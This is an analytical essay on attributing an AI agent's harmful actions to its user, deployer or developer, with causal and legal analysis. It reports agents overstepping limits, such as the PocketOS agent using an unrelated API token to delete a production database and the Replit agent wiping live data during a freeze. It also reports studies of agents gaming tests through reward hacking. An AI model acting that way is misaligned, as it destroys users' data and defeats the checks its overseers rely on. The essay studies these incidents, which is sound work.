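# Could interpretability evidence show whether an AI agent's action came from its user or its developer?

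## The user, the developer and the agent between them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so its output can send an email or delete a file. The user usually states a goal and leaves most of the steps open. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that anticipating every scenario in the instructions is impractical, so delegated tasks tend to be under-specified and the agent has to fill the gaps. If a step it chooses does harm, the user may say that nobody asked for it, while the company that trained the model may say the agent was only following the user's instruction.

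Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. Its methods might help with such a dispute, and their results might even serve as evidence. How much they can help depends on how an agent comes to act, which more than two parties influence.

### From training to action

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it does this, and a large model has billions of them. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, it adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In post-training, it adjusts them further so that the outputs suit an assistant. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes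 the highly rated kind more probable. In a variant, another AI model does the rating. After training, the weights don't change in ordinary use and are the same for every customer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists the training data: public internet text up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. So many people outside the company, including some users, influenced the model's weights, though the developer chose what to include and what to reward.

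A model can also reproduce text from its training long afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and later published it as Claude's "constitution", at more than 35,000 tokens. This complicates tracing an action, because a sentence that the developer wrote can shape what an agent does without appearing in the record of what the agent read during the task.

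The deployer is the company that builds a product around the model. It writes the loop, picks the tools and supplies a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. These instructions can greatly affect the model's behavior. Lawfare attributes the hostile replies of Microsoft's early Bing Chat to system-level instructions that stressed secrecy and brand protection. Anthropic's announcement *Claude’s new constitution* lists the same parties as the model's "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

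The user's instruction follows the system prompt, and then a loop starts. The model writes either a message or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Files, web pages and error messages enter the model's input this way, and whoever wrote them can influence what the model does next. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page or file in the hope that an agent will read and follow them.

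Last comes chance. The model only assigns probabilities, and the software draws each token at random according to them. Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt, u for the user's instruction and h for everything the run has accumulated up to step t. The agent's output at that step is then a random draw:

a(t) ~ p_θ( · | s, u, h(t) )

The developer sets θ, the deployer sets s and the user sets u. The history h contains both third parties' text and the model's own earlier outputs, so an unlikely output early on can change the probabilities of everything after it. If an instruction leads to a destructive step in one run out of 500 and 10,000 people give that instruction, about 20 of them will lose something, even though all 10,000 used the same weights and typed the same words. Gabison and Xian list this instability across trials among the ways current agents fall short of human agents.

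Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and other models on coding problems it had made impossible to solve, so that a model could only give up or cheat. With minimal instructions, an automatic classifier flagged cheating by Opus 4.6 in 50% of cases. When the prompt asked the model to report unreasonable tasks and not to hard-code the test cases, the rate fell to 23%, though the weights were the same. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which has different weights, the classifier flagged 30% of cases with minimal instructions. Changing either the prompt or the model changed the rate, so the cheating can't be attributed to just one of them from these results.

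### Four kinds of evidence

To find out why an agent took an action, an investigator can examine the record of the run, the model's behaviour in tests, its internal computation, and its stated reasoning. Anthropic used all four when it assessed Opus 4.6 before release.

The record, or trajectory, contains the messages, tool calls and their results in order. Anthropic ran an automatic monitor over roughly 10% of the model's actions while its own engineers were using it, and examined those the monitor flagged. A good record establishes what happened, but it can't show what would have happened if the user had worded the request differently.

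Behavioural interpretability explains a model by how its outputs change with its inputs, so it requires running the model again but not access to its internals. In one test, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had gone wrong, had Opus 4.6 and its predecessor each respond five times from the same material to average out chance, and counted how often the fault recurred. Even in this simple design, a new response sometimes began with a question to the user or an earlier tool call, which often left nothing to compare.

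Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. A model produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers with access to the weights can record and alter them. Anthropic's tools included sparse autoencoders, which break the activations into recurring patterns that people can often recognise as concepts, and attribution graphs, which trace how these patterns contribute to an output. This is the only one of the four methods that examines a model's internal computations directly, and outsiders cannot use it on a closed model like Claude without the developer's help.

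Models also write about their own conduct. Many produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before they answer or act. This text is part of the input to the action that follows, so it can influence that action, whereas an explanation written afterwards, on request, cannot. Anthropic reported no seriously misleading reasoning in Opus 4.6, but added that its tools for checking this in depth "remain limited".

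### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database those firms depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding product from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That makes Anthropic the developer, Anysphere the deployer and PocketOS the user. The AI Incident Database instead lists Cursor as the developer, on its *Cursor* page, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Calling PocketOS a deployer is partly justified, because it had written standing project rules for the agent.

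The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software where a mistake should do no harm, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes as a digital key that lets one program prove to another that it has permission to act. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the identifier of the storage volume that held the production database. Railway's system ran the command without asking for confirmation, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

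Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main facts but disputes the complaint that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that the same deletion through Railway's dashboard could have been undone within 48 hours, and says Railway has since extended this delay to the route the agent took. Crane first believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours and Crane's confirmation on the Monday that Railway had recovered the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s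 Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained, which contradicts Abdelwahab's statement that the customer had everything back. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly.

The customer and the host do agree about the agent. Crane wrote that it acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Abdelwahab that it "wasn't told to delete a database". They are probably right, but both had reasons to say so. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Railway's system had just executed the command. Neither of them published the instruction that PocketOS typed. Crane published the deletion command, but not the steps between the credential error and the deletion. The instruction and those steps are the parts of the record that would matter most.

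Crane did publish the agent's reply when he asked it why it had deleted the volume. Most headlines were about this "confession", in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. One of them, from its system rules, forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule does not literally cover it. In its reply, the agent applied the rule by analogy, saying that deleting a volume is far worse. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. If that is accurate, the agent deleted the volume deliberately but lost the live data because it was wrong about what the volume was connected to. But the reply is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model produced it after the event, in answer to a pointed question. Live Science cautions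 that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them, sometimes in a way that appeases the user.

Anthropic's findings from two months earlier are more useful, though mixed. During internal use, a member of staff asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the model was not logged in. It searched for an access token, found one that belonged to someone else, and used it without asking. In another case it destroyed a user's existing changes in a code repository. Both cases look a lot like PocketOS, and they suggest a habit the model brought with it. But in a test of more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about destructive steps, including deleting data volumes. Its safety scores also rose noticeably when Anthropic added a prompt about following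 instructions and checking with the user when in doubt, so the text a deployer or user supplies affects this behaviour too.

Similar cases keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a later one in which the result was, if anything, further from the request. Yet some officials doubt that agents depart from their instructions at all. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports the remark and notes that the PocketOS case complicates it, because the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access that people had given it.

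"What it had been told" is hard to apply to the PocketOS run as a whole, and somewhat easier to apply to its parts. PocketOS wanted a staging task done, which presumably included getting past the credential mismatch somehow. Coding agents routinely open files. It is much harder to read the request as covering taking a key from an unrelated file and using it for something other than its purpose, and harder still to read it as covering the deletion of a volume. Nobody wanted to lose the live database, and the agent later said that even its command was not aimed at that.

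## What it means for an action to come from an instruction

People who argue about where an agent's action came from tend to mean one of three things. The first is that the instruction entailed the action, so anyone carrying it out properly would have done the same. To check this, an investigator has to interpret the instruction. The second is that the action wouldn't have happened with a different instruction, or with none. Checking this requires working out what the agent would have done in those cases. The third is that information the agent used, such as a name or a file path, came from the instruction, which the investigator has to check by tracing data through the record.

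Whether the PocketOS deletion came from the instruction depends on which meaning we use. If the customer and the host are right that nobody asked for a deletion, the instruction didn't entail it. But the agent wouldn't have run without the staging task, so the instruction did make a difference in a weak sense. It is more interesting to ask whether a more careful instruction would have prevented the deletion, but nobody has published the evidence needed to answer that. As for information, the key came from a file on the user's machine and, as far as anyone has reported, not from the instruction. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored that key if it had known the key could delete volumes.

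So PocketOS could truthfully say that its instruction didn't call for the deletion, and Anthropic could truthfully reply that the deletion wouldn't have happened without PocketOS's instruction and key. Conversely, if an agent always backs up a database before working on it and a user asks for a backup, the instruction calls for the backup but makes no difference to whether it happens.

### Entailed, permitted and excluded

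Most disputes are about entailment, so it needs an exact definition. Take the instruction u together with its context c, meaning the standing rules in force and whatever anyone competent in that line of work would take for granted. Let W(u, c) be the set of competent ways of carrying out the instruction from start to finish that reach its goal and stay within the limits in c. If there are none, let W contain only stopping and reporting the problem. Then:

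- The instruction **entails** an action if the action occurs in every way in W.
- It **permits** the action if the action occurs in some of these ways but not all.
- It **excludes** the action if the action occurs in none of them.

An introduced choice is an action the agent took that the instruction permitted or excluded. The provision for stopping and reporting is needed because an impossible task would otherwise leave W empty, which would make every action both entailed and excluded.

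Some exclusions are easy to recognise. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes how Replit's coding agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Lemkin, the customer testing it. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and no competent way of working under a freeze includes changing the live database.

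It is harder to tell whether an action came from an instruction when the user never mentioned the means. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The instruction entails entering payment details, because no booking goes through without them. (Agency law reaches a similar result for human agents through implied authority.) If two flights tie for cheapest, the instruction permits either. What an instruction entails also depends on limits that nobody wrote down. Suppose the PocketOS agent could only have finished its task with the key from the unrelated file. The instruction still wouldn't entail taking the key if the context includes the ordinary rule that one doesn't use keys issued for other purposes. The agent would then have had no acceptable way to finish, and should have stopped and said so.

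An ambiguous instruction needs testing under each reasonable reading. Yao discusses a *New York Times* case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao notes that the language of authorisation can be read two ways here, since someone may authorise broad outreach while wanting only meetings. Neither reading entails a sponsorship, because people can get meetings at Davos without one. The sponsorship was therefore an introduced choice, and the ambiguity only affects whether the instruction permitted or excluded it.

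A single action can also have several descriptions, and a person may intend it under some of them and not others. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man working a pump that fills a household's water tank. Someone has poisoned the source, so by moving the handle the man is also poisoning the people in the house. Donald Davidson's example from 1963 is a person who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

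Whether an instruction entails an action also depends on how the action is described. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a particular staging volume, and neither of them could know that the live database is on it. The instruction entails "deleting that volume". "Destroying the live database" describes the same event, but hardly anyone would say that the instruction required it. So the actions in W must be described in terms that a competent person could have used at the time.

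Both sides can use this to their advantage. An instruction may entail sending an email, but it almost never entails sending those exact words at that exact minute, so a user can make nearly anything look like the agent's own choice by describing it in enough detail. A developer can do the opposite by describing the action broadly, such as calling a deletion "fixing the staging environment". The parties should probably agree on a description before anyone runs a test, and choose the least detailed one that still captures the complaint. For PocketOS that might be "deleting a storage volume without asking", which was an introduced choice according to the published accounts.

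### Other sources of an introduced choice

Even if investigators establish that an action was an introduced choice, it may not have come from the developer. It could have come from the system prompt, which the deployer wrote. Another company may have fine-tuned the model, changing its weights with further training after the developer released them. An attacker may have injected text through a web page, or the model may have sampled an unlikely token at a point where it changed the action.

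An action can also come from other agents, and there is good experimental evidence for this. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

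Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

These problems are also a hard case for the definition of entailment. If the goal was to pass every test, the agent could not reach it honestly, so the instruction entails writing ABORT. Vaid also counted an agent as honest if it submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. This treats correct code as the goal, so the instruction permits writing ABORT but does not entail it. Both readings exclude the cheat, so people can evidently agree on what an instruction ruled out even when they disagree about what it required.

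Teammates were only one influence. In the first round, while the shared file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence that only the teams had received, which explained that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence was true and didn't give permission to cheat, and a deployer might write one like it without considering its effect.

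Labels also affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an accepted label works as permission and that the cheat also shows the next agent a method that passes. The agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can leave out what caused the behaviour.

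Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison is less controlled than the others, since Vaid planted one cheater in each network but didn't choose which other agents would cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a related worry about a case in which agents picked up exploits from a shared message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced only agents already inclined to cheat. That doesn't undermine Vaid's main result, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw in that experiment.

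The other agents' influence is also only a partial explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, so the behaviour may come partly from the developer. Someone also set up the team and wrote the software that labelled the code. If a user set up the team, the other agents' influence comes partly from that user.

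### Causes that interact

Vaid's figures for other models make it hard to say how much the teammates contributed, because the effect depends on the model. With one accepted cheat in the file instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna (52 points), from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 (77 points), and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra (41 points). When the effect of one cause depends on another, statisticians say that the causes interact.

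In a 1974 paper on genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin separates two problems that people often confuse. One is finding which of two alternative causes produced a result, and the other is dividing a result among causes that produced it jointly. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid. When one of them only prepares mortar for the other, though, comparing amounts of mortar and brick can't tell us how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign them quantities for an individual event.

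Some disputes about agents involve alternative causes. For example, a good record may show whether an account number came from the user's message or from an injected web page. But an agent needs both a model and some text to act, so asking whether the instruction or the model caused an action usually treats two joint causes as if they were alternatives.

Under the usual legal test, an act is a "but-for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test identifies causes but doesn't divide the harm among them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, which makes each a but-for cause. The paper also defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If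 a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each of the winner's voters has degree 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each has degree 1. The lightning and the match also get 1 each, so the scores aren't shares of a fixed total. In the PocketOS case, the task, the agent's choice, the stored key and an interface that deleted volumes immediately would plausibly all score 1.

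Halpern's scheme measures blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. If PocketOS didn't know what its key could do, and had no reason to know, its blame is lower but its causal role is the same.

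The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose a careless prompt and an injected web page would each have been enough to make an agent leak a file. If an investigator removes only one of them and reruns the agent, it still leaks the file, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases by asking whether the result depends on a cause under certain other contingencies, such as the absence of the other cause. But the answer then depends on which events the analyst includes in the causal model. A model that leaves out Railway's interface, for example, can't identify that interface as a cause, and two closely related models can give opposite verdicts. Halpern and Pearl call this a feature, because it directs the argument to which model describes the world better. That seems right in principle, but in a lawsuit each side will propose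 the model that suits it.

A worked example shows what happens when someone insists on numbers anyway. Suppose a careless instruction went to model Y, the agent deleted a database, and tests give these chances of a deletion:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Careful instruction | 0% | 3% |
| Careless instruction | 2% | 60% |

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as

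κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋p]

Here ω is the harm, τ is the trajectory, and τ₋p is a counterfactual trajectory with party p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If a careful instruction is the neutral version of the user's decision, the user's contribution is 60 − 3 = 57 percentage points. If model X is the neutral version of the developer's decision, the developer's contribution is 60 − 2 = 58 points. These add up to 115 points, more than the 60% chance of a deletion, because most of the risk depended on both parties' decisions and the formula counts that shared risk twice.

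Hu and colleagues use these raw figures to assign each party a responsibility weight in proportion to its contribution. They set the weight to zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, and assign any remainder to institutions such as standards bodies. If both parties could have foreseen the harm and there is no remainder, the user gets 49.6% of the responsibility and the developer 50.4%. But their conditions don't determine how large the remainder should be, so these weights can't be calculated from the table alone.

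The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids the double counting. Start from a careful instruction and model X, and change one thing at a time. If the instruction changes first, it adds 2 points and the model then adds 58. If the model changes first, it adds 3 and the instruction then adds 57. Averaging over the two orders gives:

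- instruction: (2 + 57) / 2 = 29.5 points
- model: (3 + 58) / 2 = 30.5 points

These shares do add up to 60. The careless instruction adds 2 points on its own, and model Y adds 3. The other 55 points appear only when the two are together, and the formula gives half to each. It splits them equally because Shapley required it to treat contributors alike when their contributions are interchangeable. That requirement is a principle of fairness, and no measurement of the agent supports it or could refute it.

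So the result doesn't mean that the model caused 30.5 of every 60 deletions. Assume that switching to the careful instruction or to model X never causes a deletion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Then out of 60 deletions, the careful instruction would have prevented 57 and model X would have prevented 58, so for at least 55 of them either change would have been enough. There is no separate group of deletions that belongs to the instruction. (Researchers also compute Shapley values over the steps of a run, and the same caution applies.)

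The split also depends on what the careless instruction is compared with. If the alternative is no instruction, in which case neither model deletes anything, the shares become 31 points for the instruction and 29 for the model. The larger share moves from the developer to the user, even though the incident is the same.

Averaging over many users doesn't fix this. If 90% of users write careful instructions, replacing model X with model Y raises the overall chance of a deletion by 8.5 points. If only 10% do, the increase is 52.5 points. Lewontin made the same complaint about heritability, which depends on the mix of genes and environments in the population sampled. He thought geneticists should instead study the whole table of outcomes, which they call the norm of reaction. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* describes how the philosopher Philip Kitcher, by contrast,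 defended both the distinction between genes and environment and the value of heritability studies. But for a dispute about one incident, Lewontin's advice seems sound, because an expert who reports only "30.5 points to the model" leaves out most of the information in the four percentages.

### An argument in four premises

Interpretability evidence would settle a dispute of this kind if the following argument were sound:

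1. There is a fact about whether the instruction required the act.
2. Some test tracks that fact.
3. Analysts know the test's error rate, and a second analyst would agree with the first.
4. No interested party shaped the result.

Therefore the evidence would hold up.

"Required" means "entailed" here, and the argument fails if that meaning shifts. This is a real risk because most interpretability methods measure difference or information instead. Rerunning an agent with another instruction shows whether the instruction made a difference, and tracing a computation may show which text the agent used. A model's weights don't determine what a user's sentence required, but experiments can still provide indirect evidence about entailment. If a competent agent completes the task even once without the disputed action, and stays within the limits, the instruction didn't entail that action. A hundred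 runs that all include the action wouldn't prove that the instruction entailed it, because the models might only share a habit.

One reason to doubt Premise 1 is that "competent" is vague, so for some actions there may be no fact about whether every competent way of following the instruction includes them. There are still facts in the clear cases. For example, the instruction in the Replit case clearly excluded changes to live data. But because of the borderline cases, a test needs a third possible verdict, "undetermined", and a method that always returns yes or no will sometimes give a definite answer where there is none. Even an explicit written rule takes judgment to apply. Only 78% of the submissions that Vaid's automatic detector flagged in the first experiment were real cheats, though with a revised detector the figure was above 99% in the next six. Vaid also had to decide that a general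 formula that happened to fit the visible tests was honest.

A more radical doubt comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, which Saul Kripke developed into a sceptical argument in 1982. Any finite set of words and past examples is compatible with indefinitely many ways of continuing, so perhaps nothing about an instruction makes one of them the required one. If the argument succeeds, it applies equally to contracts, recipes and military orders, yet people can tell when someone has disobeyed those. A common reply is that the shared practice of people who give and follow such instructions determines what the instructions require. This reply is enough for premise 1, but it makes what an instruction requires a social fact. An investigator would have to consult engineers to find out what "fix the staging environment" required, because scanning the model would not be enough.

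Heyneman may have had only meetings in mind while typing words that allowed more, which raises the question of whose meaning counts. Yao argues that looking inside either the user or the agent won't work, because human intent is hard to prove when instructions are underspecified and interpretability isn't yet reliable enough for a court to depend on. Yao would instead use the interaction log to find where the run left the authorised undertaking. This argument is a good reason not to make private intentions the standard, but it doesn't threaten premise 1 if the standard is what a competent reader would have taken the instruction to require, given the context available at the time. Under that standard, the user may lose some disputes despite having honestly meant something narrower.

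The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that if agents do most of the work in some trade, people may come to judge competence by what agents usually do. Suppose most coding agents start using whatever keys they find. That could come to look like a normal way of doing the job, and the instruction would then permit an act it once excluded, because of habits that developers trained into their models. The best reply is to tie the standard to what people giving such instructions could reasonably expect on the date of the incident, and to have people without a stake in the dispute judge it. This keeps premise 1 true, but it makes the argument depend more on premise 4, since whoever chooses the judges and writes down the context influences the answer before any test begins.

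## What courts and statutes ask about the source of an action

There is no general legal rule for deciding who an agent's action came from. A claimant has to bring a particular claim, such as breach of contract, product defect or hacking, and prove its elements. Some elements depend on what the user's words allowed, and others on whether another design would have prevented the harm. In one recent case, the deciding fact was which party's computer had connected to the other's. So the same interpretability evidence could be decisive in one lawsuit and irrelevant in another about the same incident.

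### Authority

The closest legal test of what an instruction entailed comes from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The standard summary of the US rules is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the words or conduct of the principal (the person the agent acts for) specify or imply, and anything necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The scope of that authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

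This covers more than the actions an instruction entails. If two flights tie for cheapest, a human assistant has authority to book either, though the instruction entails neither. To escape a booking, a user would therefore have to show that no reasonable agent would have understood the instruction to cover it. Showing that the agent introduced a choice isn't enough. Heyneman could probably meet that test for the Davos sponsorship, because a sensible assistant would have asked before committing $31,000. Even then, the organisers could argue apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own conduct gave outsiders good reason to believe the agent was authorised.

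Software doesn't fit these rules exactly, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person with legal capacity, as the slides *Delegating to Machines* point out. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's prediction that courts will instead ask whether the company or individual that deployed the system authorised its conduct. But agency law can apply to a vendor too. A court let discrimination claims against the software vendor Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

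Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts don't need to decide whether an AI system has intentions. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts already infer it from conduct or attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Their main contract example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. US statutes on electronic contracts also recognise deals that software makes without human review, and Gervais and Nay find the necessary intent in the decision to deploy the software for that purpose.

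*Lucy v. Zehmer* supports using a competent reader's understanding of an instruction, rather than the user's private meaning, as the standard for premise 1. The rule about electronic contracts is less helpful to a user who complains about an introduced choice. If deploying the agent supplies the intent, it may not matter much to the other party whether the user asked for that particular deal.

### Design and care

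A product liability claim usually centers on the product's design. Under the US Restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A negligence claim concerns a party's conduct, specifically whether it took reasonable care against harms it should have foreseen.

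The two claims rest on different comparisons. In the earlier example, a careless instruction led model Y to delete a database in 60% of runs. A claimant suing the developer would argue that, with the same careless instruction, a design like model X would have cut the risk to 2%. The developer, blaming the user, would argue that a careful instruction to model Y would have cut it to 3%. Both arguments can succeed, because tort law accepts that a harm can have several but-for causes. Many US states then divide the damages by comparative fault, which depends heavily on how each party behaved. A court can do this without a causal split like the one the Shapley value produces.

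Counterfactual tests also look most useful in these claims, provided that the alternative design was available and practical at the time. But the claimant must first show that product liability law applies. Gervais and Nay explain that US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants had to prove a specific human error, and that courts in recent AI cases increasingly analyse product design and foreseeable use instead.

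The European Union has settled this point by statute. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, explains that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The directive would not have helped PocketOS, however, because it excludes the loss of data used for work. (It also contains disclosure duties and presumptions that affect who has to prove what.)

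Foreseeability is hard to apply to either party. Yao notes that a developer can't predict which particular error a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will choose. Some scholars answer that courts should ask whether that general class of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but doubts that it can divide fault between the parties. This approach gives a developer's own test reports some legal importance. Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found someone else's access token and used it without asking. A claimant could cite that report to show that the general risk was foreseeable to Anthropic, and Anthropic could reply that it had warned its customers by publishing the report.

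### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In 2026 a federal appeals court applied it to an AI agent for the first time. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site and sued in November 2025.

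On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Mondaq, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation, and ordered it to stop using AI agents there and to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily given that party their passwords. On that reasoning, the shoppers' permission was not enough once Amazon had refused Perplexity access.

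The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and on 4 August a three-judge panel vacated it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant works, which persuaded the judges. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The panel read "whoever" in the statute as meaning a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). It therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

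The panel had two further reasons for caution. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court in *Power Ventures* had focused on authorisation and assumed that the defendant was the one accessing Facebook. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, because Amazon's reading could have made ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute also failed. That statute defines access more broadly, but the panel still looked for the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

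The result depended on the meaning of one word and on the route that the data took. The panel did not have to determine why the Assistant chose any particular step, and an analysis of its weights would not have changed the outcome. The case also did not involve an introduced choice like the one in PocketOS, since the users wanted the Assistant to shop on Amazon. The ruling does not establish that users are responsible for whatever their agents do. McCarthy quotes the panel's disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. As ZwillGen points out, it also did not rule out that a developer might control some other agent closely enough for the developer itself to count as accessing a computer.

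Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returns to the district court with at least one relevant dispute unresolved. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* describes an allegation that Perplexity changed the Assistant's identifying text after Amazon began blocking it. If that is true, the evasion was Perplexity's design choice and would be harder to attribute to a shopper who only asked for a product.

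### Outputs drawn from training data

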